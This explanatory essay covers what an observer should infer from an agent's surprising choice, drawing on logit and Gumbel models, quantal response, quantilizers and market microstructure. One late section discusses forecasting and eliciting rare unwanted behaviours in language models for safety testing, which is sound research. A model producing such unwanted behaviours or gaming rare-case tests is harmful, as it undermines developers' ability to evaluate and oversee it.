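The Gumbel and mirrored Gumbel rows have the same probabilities. As *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* points out, the difference between two errors has the same distribution in both cases, so the two models predict the same choice probabilities when there are only two options. The expected achieved estimate before the move is also the same, because the better of two values equals one of them plus any amount by which the other exceeds it. The observer therefore can't learn which kind of error she makes from the frequencies of Deep Blue's two-way choices, however many she records. She needs other evidence, such as a comparison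 of her past ratings of moves with the program's.

### Why many good rivals don't rescue the claim

Arbital's argument for the stronger claim is that an unlikely move had to beat all the other moves, not just the favourite. One rival can lose because of a single flaw, but if there are ten good rivals, the observer would have to have overrated all ten, which takes ten separate errors. It is more likely that the observer made one large error by underrating the move that Deep Blue played.

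When there are many good rivals, the observer should mostly conclude that Deep Blue rated the move it chose higher than she expected. Suppose she expects Deep Blue to rate ten moves at 2 and an eleventh at 0, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Deep Blue plays the eleventh, which had a probability of about 1 in 1,100. Her estimate of that move's rating rises from 0 to 3.04, while her estimate for each rival falls only from 2 to 1.70. With a single rival, the rise and the fall were both 1.32.

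But Deep Blue can still be doing worse than she expected. With ten promising moves, she should already have expected at least one of them to be considerably better than it looked, so her expected achieved estimate before the move was 3.54, well above the 2 points she gave to any single move. After Deep Blue plays the eleventh move, it is 3.04, half a point lower, even though that move is much better than she thought.

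Arbital's reasoning has a gap because it draws a conclusion about the rest of the game by comparing the chosen move with the observer's earlier estimate of that same move. Whether she should now expect the agent to do better depends on how the chosen move compares with what she had expected the best move to be worth. Adding more equally good rival moves with normally distributed errors makes the fall in her expectations smaller, but never turns it into a rise.

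### The general condition

Whether surprise is good or bad news depends on the shape of the observer's errors, and the condition can be stated exactly when her errors about different moves are independent and all have the same distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that an error is at most t, let f(t) be its density, and let

r(t) = f(t) / F(t)

*Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures* (2009) uses this ratio, the reversed hazard rate, to compare distributions. It measures how likely an error is to lie just below t, given that it is no higher than t. The rule is as follows:

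- If ln r(t) curves downwards (r is log-concave), less likely moves come with lower achieved estimates.
- If ln r(t) is a straight line (r is log-linear), the achieved estimate is the same whichever move the agent plays.
- If ln r(t) curves upwards (r is log-convex), less likely moves come with higher achieved estimates.

The proof is short. For the agent to play move k with a value estimate of m, the error for k must equal m − vₖ, where vₖ is the observer's expectation for k, and every other value estimate must be below m. The probability density for this is

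f(m − vₖ) × Π F(m − vⱼ), with the product taken over every rival j.

Multiplying and dividing by F(m − vₖ) turns the expression into r(m − vₖ) times the product of F(m − vⱼ) over all the moves, including k. That product is the same whichever move the agent plays, so the move affects the distribution of the achieved estimate only through r(m − vₖ).

The evidence that an unlikely move C provides about the achieved estimate, relative to the favourite A, is the ratio r(m − v_C) / r(m − v_A). Since v_C is lower than v_A, the numerator is the value of r at a point further to the right. If ln r curves downwards, it falls faster (or rises more slowly) further to the right, so the ratio shrinks as m grows. High achieved estimates then become relatively less likely after C than after A. Statisticians call this relation between two distributions the likelihood ratio order, and *Estimation of a Likelihood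 Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) notes that it implies the usual stochastic order. The achieved estimate is therefore at least as likely to exceed any threshold after A as after C, and its average can't be higher after C. If ln r curves upwards, the ratio grows with m and these conclusions are reversed.

For Gumbel errors with scale β, r(t) is proportional to exp(−t/β), so its logarithm is a straight line and an unexpected move doesn't change the observer's estimate of how well the agent is doing. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the second derivative of ln r(t) is minus the variance of an error known to be below t. This is always negative, so ln r(t) is concave. The mirrored Gumbel distribution also has a log-concave r, and the fall in the table is larger than with normal errors.

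Fréchet errors, for which r is log-convex, show why an unexpected move can mean that the agent is doing better than expected. Large normal errors become rare so quickly that one that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it only slightly. With Fréchet errors, the higher the threshold, the further past it the error tends to go, so a move that seemed to be well behind and still came out best has probably won by a lot. If the errors all have the same shape, Arbital's stronger claim therefore requires the observer's largest underestimates to be more extreme than the Gumbel distribution allows. That may well be true of a weak player who misses whole combinations, but it depends on the player and has to be checked, because it doesn't follow from Deep Blue being an optimiser.

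This condition doesn't cover an observer who is much more certain about some moves than others. In the example with the known favourite, all the errors were normally distributed, but the unlikely move was still good news because the errors had different sizes.

### How special is the Gumbel case?

Surprise can also be uninformative for a reason unrelated to Gumbel errors. Fosgerau and colleagues describe a contest between firms that employ scientists. Each scientist independently produces an idea, all the scientists are equally good, and the firm with the best idea wins. A firm with 10 of the 100 scientists wins one time in ten. When it wins, its idea is on average as good as the winning idea of a firm with 60 scientists, however the quality of ideas is distributed. The small firm was unlikely to win because it had few ideas, though each was as likely to be the best as any other scientist's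 idea.

The amateur's probabilities for Deep Blue could have the same origin. Suppose she can imagine 100 plans for Deep Blue that look equally promising, and 60 of them begin with the rook move, 30 with the pawn move and 10 with the bishop sacrifice. If her errors about the plans are independent and of the same kind, she will give the three moves 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The sacrifice will surprise her by 2.30, as before, but it should not change how well she expects Deep Blue to do.

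Fosgerau and colleagues' theorem covers both this case and the Gumbel case. For a broad family of distributions, which allows some dependence between the options, the invariance property holds for every group of options exactly when the options' cumulative distributions are positive powers of one another. The cumulative distribution for a firm with n scientists is that of a single idea raised to the power n. Raising a Gumbel cumulative distribution to a positive power shifts the distribution up or down without changing its shape. A move that looks worse is therefore statistically the same as a move with fewer plans behind it, which is why the running example gave 3.35 in every row.

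For most other distributions, looking worse is not the same as having fewer chances. Fosgerau and colleagues credit Strauss (1979) with showing that, among models with independent errors added to fixed values, only the logit model has the invariance property. In *Invariance of conditional maximum utility* (2007), De Palma and Kilani required only the average achieved value, not its whole distribution, to be the same after every choice. They found that, among models whose independent errors share a common distribution, still only the logit model meets this weaker condition. If the errors have even a slightly different shape, an observer should therefore expect a surprising move to be some evidence that the agent is doing better or worse than expected.

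All of these results leave out the possibility that the amateur misjudges the whole position, an error that the choice of move can't reveal. In chess, that error may affect her forecast of the game's outcome more than anything she learns from a surprising move.

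## What changes when the move was drawn at random?

RandomBlue draws its move from the observer's own forecast instead of choosing it by estimated value, as an optimiser would. Its chance of playing a given move is therefore the same however highly Deep Blue rates that move. This makes the covariance in the general formula for the revision zero, so the observer learns nothing about how Deep Blue rates any option, even from a very unlikely move.

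In the running example, the observer expects Deep Blue to rate moves A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, with Gumbel errors and β = 1. The table shows the rating she expects Deep Blue to give the move played, depending on who plays it.

| Move played | Probability | If Deep Blue plays it | If RandomBlue plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (not yet moved) | – | 3.35 | 2.64 |
| A | 0.705 | 3.35 | 3 |
| B | 0.260 | 3.35 | 2 |
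| C | 0.035 | 3.35 | 0 |

The observer's expectation for RandomBlue, 2.64, is the average of 3, 2 and 0, weighted by the probabilities of the moves. If RandomBlue plays C, her expectation drops to 0. If Deep Blue plays C, her expectation stays at 3.35, because C must have been much better than it looked.

Arbital concludes that after an unlikely move by RandomBlue, the observer should expect to beat it sooner. This is more reliable than Arbital's matching conclusion about Deep Blue, which can fail for some patterns of error in the observer's judgment. The RandomBlue conclusion requires only that she gave the move a low probability because she thought it was poor. Sometimes she has another reason, such as when two almost identical versions of a good sacrifice split its probability. Each version is then fairly unlikely, but RandomBlue loses nothing by playing one of them.

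### The entropy gap

The difference between 3.35 and 2.64 is 0.71, which is also the observer's average surprise. Information theorists call the average surprise of a forecast its entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of the choice among the three moves is 0.246 + 0.350 + 0.118 = 0.714. With Gumbel errors, the gap between the two players always equals β times this entropy.

1. Let V be the expected achieved estimate of the optimiser, which is β ln Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/β), or 3.35 here.
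2. Take logarithms in the logit rule and multiply by β. The result is vₖ = V + β ln pₖ, so a move that RandomBlue plays is worth β × surprise less than V.
3. Average over the moves, weighted by their probabilities. RandomBlue's average is Σₖ pₖvₖ = V − βH.

If the observer can predict the move with certainty, the entropy is zero and the two players are equally good. The gap between them is widest when she gives every move the same probability, and with 20 legal moves it reaches 3.00β. An observer who spreads her probabilities evenly to ensure calibration therefore also produces the weakest copy.

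With other error distributions, β times the entropy only approximates the gap. In the earlier example of two moves with normal errors, the observer expected Deep Blue to achieve 2.05. A randomised copy would average 1.84, so the gap is 0.21. The Gumbel formula with the same standard deviation also gives 0.21. The gap can't be negative under any distribution, because the highest-rated move is worth at least as much as a move picked without regard to the ratings.

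The gap helps to explain why the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue but hopes to beat RandomBlue, even though she forecasts the same moves for both. Her forecast of 60, 30 and 10 per cent has an entropy of 0.90. If β is 0.78, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about one pawn in her errors, RandomBlue's average move is 0.70 pawns worse than Deep Blue's, by Deep Blue's ratings. Over ten moves that are equally hard to predict, RandomBlue falls seven pawns behind where Deep Blue would be.

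She would do better in RandomBlue's place. Yudkowsky observed that the copy would play far worse than he would, because he would always make the best move he could see and the copy makes it only some of the time. In the amateur's position, always playing the favourite loses β times the favourite's surprise, or 0.40 pawns. The favourite has the lowest surprise of any move, so this loss can never exceed RandomBlue's average loss.

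### Would a calibrated observer's copy blunder?

In the original version of the thought experiment, Yudkowsky wrote that his copy of Kasparov would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make, such as opening the game by moving the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. A reader objected that the copy could only make moves that Yudkowsky had given some probability, so if it sometimes opens that way and Kasparov never does, Yudkowsky's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Another reader compared the passage to Moore's paradox, in which someone asserts something while saying that they don't believe it.

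The word "never" is too strong, as a third reader conceded, but RandomBlue would still blunder even if the observer were perfectly calibrated. Calibration guarantees that RandomBlue plays C as often as Deep Blue does, but not in the right positions. Suppose 1,000 positions all look to the observer like the running example. Deep Blue and RandomBlue each play C in about 35 of them. Deep Blue does so where it rates C highest, while RandomBlue's 35 are random, and on average only about one of them is also among Deep Blue's. In the other 34, Deep Blue would rate C at −0.12 on average and its own choice at 3.35, so RandomBlue loses about three and a half points each time.

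Another reader proposed a copy of Kasparov built from his own predictions. Kasparov would look at every possible position and say how likely he would be to make each move, and a computer would then pick moves at random with those probabilities. The reader claimed, without proof, that this copy would be extremely strong and would crush both Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's copy of Kasparov, and asked whether Kasparov himself could beat it. One person replied that he could, because the copy would occasionally make a mistake.

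The entropy formula supports both the assertion and the reply. Kasparov knows his own judgement well, so both β and the entropy are small. If he assigns a 90 per cent probability to his most likely move and 5 per cent to each of two others, the entropy is 0.39, and with a β of 0.1 pawns his copy loses only 0.04 pawns a move. The copy would match him exactly if he could predict himself with certainty. One reader was puzzled that imitating oneself should work better than imitating a stronger player. It does because the imitator has to fill the gaps in her knowledge of the stronger player with random draws.

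Another suggestion was that the copy loses because it draws each move separately and can't follow a plan. Readers replied that most chess programs of the time didn't keep a plan from one move to the next and still competed with the best players. The entropy gap appears within a single move, so it doesn't depend on planning either.

### Where unpredictability comes from

Real agents, like the artificial player RandomBlue, can be unpredictable even when the observer knows how they rate their options. They may make mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next, or randomise on purpose. Even if an observer assigns the same probabilities to the moves in each case, she can draw different conclusions from a rare move.

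Economists have used the same formula to describe a researcher's ignorance and a player's mistakes. In McFadden's random utility model, a person knows what each option is worth to him, but the researcher sees only part of that value. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied models of this kind to games. Its players don't always choose the best strategy, but they choose strategies with higher expected payoffs more often, and they assume that others do the same. In the most common version, their choice probabilities follow the logit rule, with the expected payoff of each action in place of the observer's expectation and λ in place of 1/β. A player with a high λ rarely chooses an action whose expected payoff is far below the best. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's probabilities follow the rule, given the expected payoffs that result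 from the other players' probabilities.

An experiment on the prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two readings differ. In a version that Cooper and colleagues ran in 1996, two players each chose whether to cooperate or defect. Both received 8 if both cooperated and 3.5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore paid more whatever the other player did. Yet in the later rounds, with players randomly re-paired each time, they cooperated 20 to 25 per cent of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, found that the logit rule with λ = 0.4 comes close to this rate, and solving their equation gives about 22 per cent.

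At that rate, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 3.2 on average. If the unseen part of the payoff is real value, a player who cooperates cares about something the payoffs leave out, such as fairness. With β = 1/0.4 = 2.5 and a surprise of 1.5, an observer who sees him cooperate should raise her estimate of what cooperating is worth to him by 3.8, which is more than the 3.2 he gives up on average. If the unseen part is error, he miscalculated, and cooperating was worth only as much to him as the payoffs imply.

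In both cases, the player's value estimate for cooperating was unexpectedly high when he chose, and the same calculation of the revision applies to that estimate. The two readings differ about the true value. When the unseen part is error, a rare choice usually gives up true value, as it does for RandomBlue.

Choice frequencies can't settle whether the term added to a player's payoff is an error in calculating his expected utility or something he cares about that the model omits. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2017) shows that its equilibrium is equivalent to one in games with perturbed payoffs. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) describes both interpretations of the added term, and notes that a player may make such errors perhaps because careful calculation takes effort.

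They also proved that a good fit may mean very little. If the added terms may have different distributions for different actions, one can choose distributions that reproduce any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The same is true if the terms have the same distribution but may depend on each other. For example, suppose two actions pay 1 and 2, and only the first has an added term, which is +2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise. The term averages zero, yet the player chooses the worse-paying action 90 per cent of the time.

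Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications assume independent terms with a common distribution, which makes the theory testable again. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, players must then cooperate less than half the time. This answers the charge that the theory can fit anything, but leaves open whether a player who cooperates is mistaken or has reasons of his own.

### Randomising on purpose

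A footballer taking a penalty wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper won't choose, and the goalkeeper wants to choose the same side as the footballer. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, uses this example to explain why game theorists recommend randomising. An opponent can exploit any predictable rule for choosing a side. The only stable arrangement in this simple game is for each player to pick a side at random with equal probability. This is called a mixed equilibrium, meaning that at least one player randomises and no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

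In other games, some moves are rarer than others in equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues discuss one in which two players each choose to insist or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the one who insists receives 6 and the other receives 2. If both make the same choice, both receive nothing. Let p be the probability that the opponent gives way. Then insisting is worth 6p on average, and giving way is worth 2(1 − p). In the symmetric equilibrium these values must be equal, since otherwise a player would always choose the better option. They are equal when p is one quarter, and both choices are then worth 1.5.

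In equilibrium, players give way only one time in four, so an observer is more surprised to see a player give way (1.39 nats) than insist (0.29 nats). But giving way isn't a mistake, and it isn't worth any more than she thought. Arbital's argument doesn't cover this case because it sets aside exact ties between moves, and in a mixed equilibrium all the moves in use are tied. She should revise her view of how the player values the options only if the player chooses a move outside the mix, which a player in equilibrium would never do.

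Real players may not be in equilibrium. When Cooper and colleagues ran this game in 1989, players gave way 37 per cent of the time. Against such opponents, insisting was worth 2.22 on average and giving way 1.26, so the rarer choice did worse. The logit rule with λ = 0.4 predicts that players give way about 39 per cent of the time, close to the observed rate. An observer who assumes that people randomise exactly as in equilibrium would miss the difference in value between the two choices.

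Icard also gives the argument against randomising. The expected value of choosing at random among options is an average of their expected values, so it can't exceed that of the best option. A goalkeeper who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the ball will go right expects to guess correctly 60 per cent of the time by diving right, but only half the time by tossing a coin. On this argument, an agent that has assigned probabilities to the situations it might face never needs to randomise, and can do so without loss only among options that are tied for best.

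*The Power of Noise*, an online essay on whether randomness is ever useful, accepts the argument but doubts that real agents always have such probabilities. A person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing on average by choosing at random, without working out how the opponent predicts him. A commenter replied that the player only needs to be unpredictable to his opponent, which doesn't require true randomness. The distinction matters little to an observer who can predict the player no better than the opponent can.

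Icard accepts two reasons for randomising. An agent unsure what to do may find that the best option it knows of involves randomness, and an otherwise ideal agent with limited memory can provably gain from a random device. Neither reason applies to a perfect chess player, since chess players move in turn and see the whole board.

Some agents randomise to learn. Icard describes a diner who could order a dish he knows or try others that might be better. One popular rule is to choose each dish with a probability proportional to how good he expects it to be. If he expects three dishes to be worth 6, 3 and 1, he has a one in ten chance of ordering the third. When he orders it, he expects it to be the worst of the three and is giving up some enjoyment tonight for the chance of better meals later. An observer who treats him as an optimiser would wrongly conclude that he expects to enjoy it most.

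### Between an optimiser and a random copy

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, an agent that combines choice with chance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. Its example of the danger of maximising is a program that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

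A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as the frequencies with which people take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the rule in closed form. An action above the expected-utility threshold has its base probability divided by q, an action below it has probability zero, and actions tied at the threshold share the remaining probability.

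A quantilizer might rate five actions at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, where people take them 1, 4, 15, 40 and 40 per cent of the time. With q at 20 per cent, it keeps the first three and draws one of them with probabilities of 5, 20 and 75 per cent. The average rating of its draws is 3.3, compared with 1.86 for the base distribution and 5 for an optimiser. With q at 100 per cent, it draws from the whole base distribution. RandomBlue is a quantilizer of this kind, with the observer's forecast as its base distribution. As q approaches zero, a quantilizer becomes an optimiser among the actions that the base distribution allows.

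When a quantilizer takes an action, an observer who knows its base distribution learns only that the action was rated in the top fifth. Suppose people take that action 1 per cent of the time. Even if she had already known it was in the top fifth, she would have given it a probability of 5 per cent, and her surprise would have been 3.00 nats. That surprise comes entirely from the random draw and carries no information about the ratings. She should revise her view of the ratings only to the extent that she had doubted the action was in the top fifth.

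The design is appealing because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. However, the design also weakens performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that limiting the strength of optimisation would restrict an agent's planning across the board, and that the added safety is unlikely to justify the lost performance.

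### Language models that sample their output

A language model writes one piece of text at a time. It scores every possible next piece, converts the scores into probabilities with the logit rule, and usually draws the next piece at random from those probabilities. Engineers call β the temperature. The model draws from its own probabilities, whereas RandomBlue draws from the observer's, but in both cases a rare draw isn't a sign that the system rated that option above the others.

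If the observer already knows the model's probabilities, she learns nothing new about it from a rare response. Usually she doesn't know them, so a rare response is evidence about how often such responses occur. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that a model shows some unwanted behaviour once in 100,000 responses, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it does so once in 100. If the first response shows the behaviour, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10 to 99 per cent. If the behaviour first appears after 100,000 responses, she can be practically certain of the lower rate. To interpret a strange response, she therefore needs to know how many ordinary ones preceded it.

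Developers face the same problem when they test a model on far fewer requests than it will later receive. If a behaviour has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing on each request, it has a 1 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tests and a 63 per cent chance in 100,000 requests. In practice, the probability varies from request to request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many requests have a small but non-zero chance of producing a given behaviour, and that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to produce it.

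Researchers measured the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and used the tail of a Gumbel distribution to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Because the method relies on so few requests, its forecasts are sensitive to which ones are in the test set.

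Researchers may know how often a rare behaviour occurs without knowing what it looks like. For *PosteriorBench* (2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues collected a billion short responses from a small language model and searched them for easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or switching into Chinese. They then tested ways to produce more responses like the rare ones they had found. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computation, but the responses differed considerably from those that arose by chance, and extra computation hardly helped. Training the model on real examples eventually produced closer matches, but finding enough examples meant running the model about a million times.

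## How can an observer tell insight from a mistake?

Most capable agents choose nearly all of their moves but occasionally slip. A grandmaster may misread a line, or a program may hit a bug, as reportedly happened to Deep Blue in its match against Kasparov. An amateur who sees Deep Blue make a strange bishop sacrifice therefore has to consider whether it chose the move or slipped. She should raise her estimate of the sacrifice if Deep Blue chose it, but keep her estimate and take the bishop if it slipped.

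Suppose an agent optimises 99 per cent of the time and otherwise plays one of 30 legal moves at random. A slip then lands on any given move once in 3,000 turns. Let p be the probability that an optimiser would play the move. By Bayes' rule,

chance that the agent chose the move = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01/30)

If the agent chose the move deliberately, the Gumbel formula raises the observer's estimate of the agent's rating for that move by −β ln p. If the agent slipped, the move carries no information about its ratings, so the estimate stays the same. The observer's overall revision is therefore −β ln p multiplied by the probability that the agent chose the move deliberately. The table gives the results for β = 1.

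| Probability that an optimiser plays the move | Chance that the agent chose it | Rise in her estimate of the move | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 96.7% | 4.46 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 74.8% | 5.17 | 1.74 |
| 0.0001 | 22.9% | 2.11 | 7.10 |
| 0.00001 | 2.9% | 0.33 | 11.18 |

As a move becomes less likely, seeing it at first leads the observer to revise its estimate of the move's value to the agent by more, because the move's value must have exceeded expectations by a larger margin for the agent to choose it. Once the move is unlikely enough, the revision shrinks sharply, because an agent choosing its best option would play the move so rarely that a mistake becomes the better explanation.

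The last column shows how far, on average, the agent's rating of the move falls short of what an optimiser would have achieved. With Gumbel errors and no slips, the observer learned nothing from a surprising move about how well the agent was doing. Once slips are possible, a surprising move is evidence that the agent is doing worse, and the expected shortfall grows as p falls. In every row the rise and the shortfall add up to −ln p, which was the whole revision without slips. Allowing for slips therefore splits that revision between a higher estimate of the agent's rating of the move and a lower estimate of how well the agent is doing.

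To tell these cases apart, the observer has to estimate separately how likely an optimiser was to play the move and how likely a slip was to produce it. Her surprise alone isn't enough. Her probability for a move now includes the chance of a slip, so it never falls below 1 in 3,000 and her surprise never exceeds 8.01. In the last three rows her surprise is 6.63, 7.75 and 7.98, while the revision drops from 5.17 to 0.33.

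### Where the revision peaks

Write a for the chance of slipping into this particular move divided by the chance that the agent optimises. Here a is (0.01/30)/0.99, or about 0.00034. The revision is then

−β ln p × p/(p + a)

Setting its derivative to zero gives p = a(−ln p − 1), which has to be solved numerically. The solution is p = 0.0018, or about 1 in 550. At the peak, the revision is exactly β less than it would be for an agent that never slips, 5.32 instead of 6.32 in this example.

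| Error rate | p at which a slip is as likely as a choice | p at which the revision peaks | Largest revision (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.0125 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 0.00034 | 0.0018 | 5.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.000033 | 0.00024 | 7.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000033 | 0.000031 | 9.37 |

Each tenfold cut in the agent's error rate raises the observer's largest revision by about two points, and the move that prompts that revision becomes seven or eight times rarer. If the agent slips once in ten moves, the observer should never revise by more than 3.38 points. She should still take a one-in-30,000 move as a probable insight if the agent slips only once in 10,000.

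### Two sources that disagree

Statisticians face the same problem when two sources of information contradict each other. Suppose a weather forecast gives 10 degrees and a garden thermometer reads 20. If both sources have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 15, which is odd because both sources would then be wrong by five standard deviations.

The compromise disappears if one source occasionally makes huge errors. Suppose the thermometer's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, scaled so that half of the errors are smaller than 1 degree. The estimate for a reading of 20 then falls to 10.2. For a reading of 110, it is 10.02, so the more extreme reading has less influence. If the two error distributions are swapped, so that the forecast has the heavy tails, the estimate for a reading of 20 becomes 19.8.

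Philip Dawid worked out conditions for this behaviour in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan found conditions that are easier to check in 1979. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed the resulting theory in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. When two sources, one of which may be prior opinion, conflict strongly enough, the one with the heavier-tailed errors gives way. Gagnon's *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression* studies how well heavy-tailed priors limit the damage when an analyst's prior beliefs conflict with the data. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the theory does not begin to cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

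The chess observer has two sources of evidence, her own judgement that the sacrifice is poor and the agent's decision to play it. With Gumbel errors, the chance that she has underrated a move by a given amount shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional point. The chance that a slip produces a particular move in the example doesn't shrink as the move gets worse, because a slip is a random draw from all the moves on the board. Errors in the agent's choice therefore have the heavier tail, so in an extreme conflict her judgement outweighs the agent's choice.

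The conclusion that extremely surprising moves are probably mistakes assumes that the agent's slips are unrelated to the quality of the move, which is a harsh assumption about a strong player. In the quantal response models of economics, for example, larger errors are rarer than smaller ones. Suppose the agent's errors become five times rarer with each additional point lost. The chance that the observer misjudged the move shrinks more slowly, so the worse a move looks, the more she should suspect an insight. If the agent's errors become only twice as rare with each point, the worst-looking moves are again probably mistakes. An extremely surprising move suggests an error only when the agent makes large errors more often than the observer does.

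### Prices that cannot tell knowledge from noise

Dealers who set share prices face this problem all day. Some people buy a share because they know something about it, others because they have a bonus to invest, and the dealer often can't tell which. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this with three kinds of trader. A single insider knows what the share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total order and set the price equal to the value they expect, given that total.

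If the value and the random orders are both normally distributed, the model has exactly one equilibrium in which prices and orders follow straight-line rules. In it the market makers move the price by

λ = √Σ / (2σ)

for each share in the unexpected total order. Σ is the variance of the share's value and σ is the standard deviation of the random orders. The price is therefore more sensitive when there is more to know about the share, and less sensitive when there is more noise.

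Suppose the share is worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the random orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is 10/2,000, or 0.005, and an unexpected order for 1,000 shares raises the price by 5. By Kyle's formula, an insider who knows the share is worth 110 will order 1,000 shares. On average, the price then rises to 105, halfway to the true value, and the insider makes 5 per share.

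The halfway point arises because, in equilibrium, the insider's orders have the same variance as the random ones, so the market makers' best guess is that half of any total came from him. The price therefore reflects half of his private information, meaning that it halves the variance of what the market makers don't know.

Unlike the chess revision, the price revision keeps growing as orders get larger. An order for 10,000 shares moves the price by 50, ten times as much as an order for 1,000, even though a total that large is seven standard deviations from the mean. The market makers never conclude that an order is too unusual to be informed. Informed and uninformed orders both have normal tails, so the market makers never attribute a large order to only one source. Real dealers also have to allow for typing errors, such as an extra zero. If the market makers here did the same, and the insider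 kept to the same rule, they would treat an order for 10,000 much as the chess observer treats a one-in-100,000 move.

The insider also adapts to being watched, which Deep Blue doesn't do when it picks a move. He orders less than he would if his orders didn't move the price, and the noise traders provide what Kyle calls camouflage. If random trading doubles, λ halves and the insider doubles his order, so the price is just as informative as before and his expected profit doubles. So when an agent has a reason to hide, an observer can't assume that more noise means less information.

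Repetition makes hiding harder. Kyle also analysed a day with many rounds of trading, in which the insider releases his information gradually. Random orders cancel out over time while his keep pointing the same way, and as the rounds come closer together, the price takes in everything he knows by the end of the day. (This assumes that the random traders act independently. If they copied one another, their orders would not cancel so neatly.)

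### A slip or a plan

Game theorists disagree about how a player should interpret another player's unexpected move. They disagree most about games in which theory predicts that the move won't happen, so nobody has a starting probability for it.

In a variant of the earlier game, two players each insist or give way. When their choices differ, the one who insists now gets 3 and the one who gives way gets 1. When their choices match, both still get nothing. Before this contest, the first player chooses whether to enter it or take a safe payment of 2, which ends the game.

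Suppose everyone expects the first player to give way in the contest and the second to insist. Entering is then worth 1 to the first player, so he should take the 2 instead. If he enters anyway, what should the second player think?

In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed treating an unexpected move as a mistake, a tremble of the hand. In his model, players mistakenly choose every option with at least a tiny probability, and he looked for strategies that still make sense as those probabilities shrink to zero. The trembles are independent, so one doesn't help predict what the player will do next. The second player should therefore infer nothing from the move and insist, as she always intended to.

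Forward induction treats the same move as deliberate. A player who gives up 2 to enter and then gives way gets at most 1, so entering makes sense only if he means to insist. He must also think there is at least a two-thirds chance that she will give way, since a two-thirds chance of getting 3 is worth the 2 he gave up. She should infer his plan, give way and take her 1, because she would get nothing if they both insisted.

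Both readings are self-consistent, but a player who allows for both can compare them. Let q be the probability that he entered on purpose and will insist, and 1 − q the probability that he slipped and will give way. Insisting is then worth 3(1 − q) to her and giving way is worth q, so she should give way only if q is above three quarters, which means deliberate entry must be more than three times as likely as a slip.

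If 5 per cent of first players enter on purpose and 1 per cent by accident, q is 83 per cent and the second player should give way. If only 2 per cent enter on purpose, q is 67 per cent and she should insist. Entering on purpose would then fail, so a first player who foresaw this wouldn't do it, and entry would look even more like an accident. The value of the move therefore depends on how the second player interprets it, whereas a chess sacrifice is sound or unsound whatever the amateur thinks of it.

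Experimental support for forward induction is mixed. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, had people play a contest of this type in which one player could take a guaranteed payoff instead. The option changed how people played, but the experimenters found only limited support for forward induction. Offering the option to one player also singles that player out, and this alone can lead both players to settle on the outcome he prefers. So a second player who gives way may not have reasoned about the first player's plan.

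Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, asked participants in a similar game for detailed reports of their thinking. Many of the reports showed an excellent understanding of the argument, and those reports were more strongly associated with the kind of play that forward induction predicts than reports of other reasoning were. At least some people therefore draw the inference and act on it.

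Forward induction can predict play poorly when players have a strong competing expectation. In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) designed a game in which forward induction points to one outcome and working backwards from the contest points to another. The contest had an obvious, relatively safe solution, which a theory by John Harsanyi and Selten selects. That theory fitted the results much better than forward induction did, although Balkenborg and Nagel think that fairness and limited reasoning also affected play.

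The cleanest test compares a move that an agent chose with one it was forced to make. In Cachon and Camerer's (1996) *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, nine players each picked a number from one to seven, and each player's payoff depended on that number and the group's median. The group could settle on several outcomes, some better for everyone than others, and it usually began with a poor one. The experimenters then charged a fee that turned the poor outcome into a loss.

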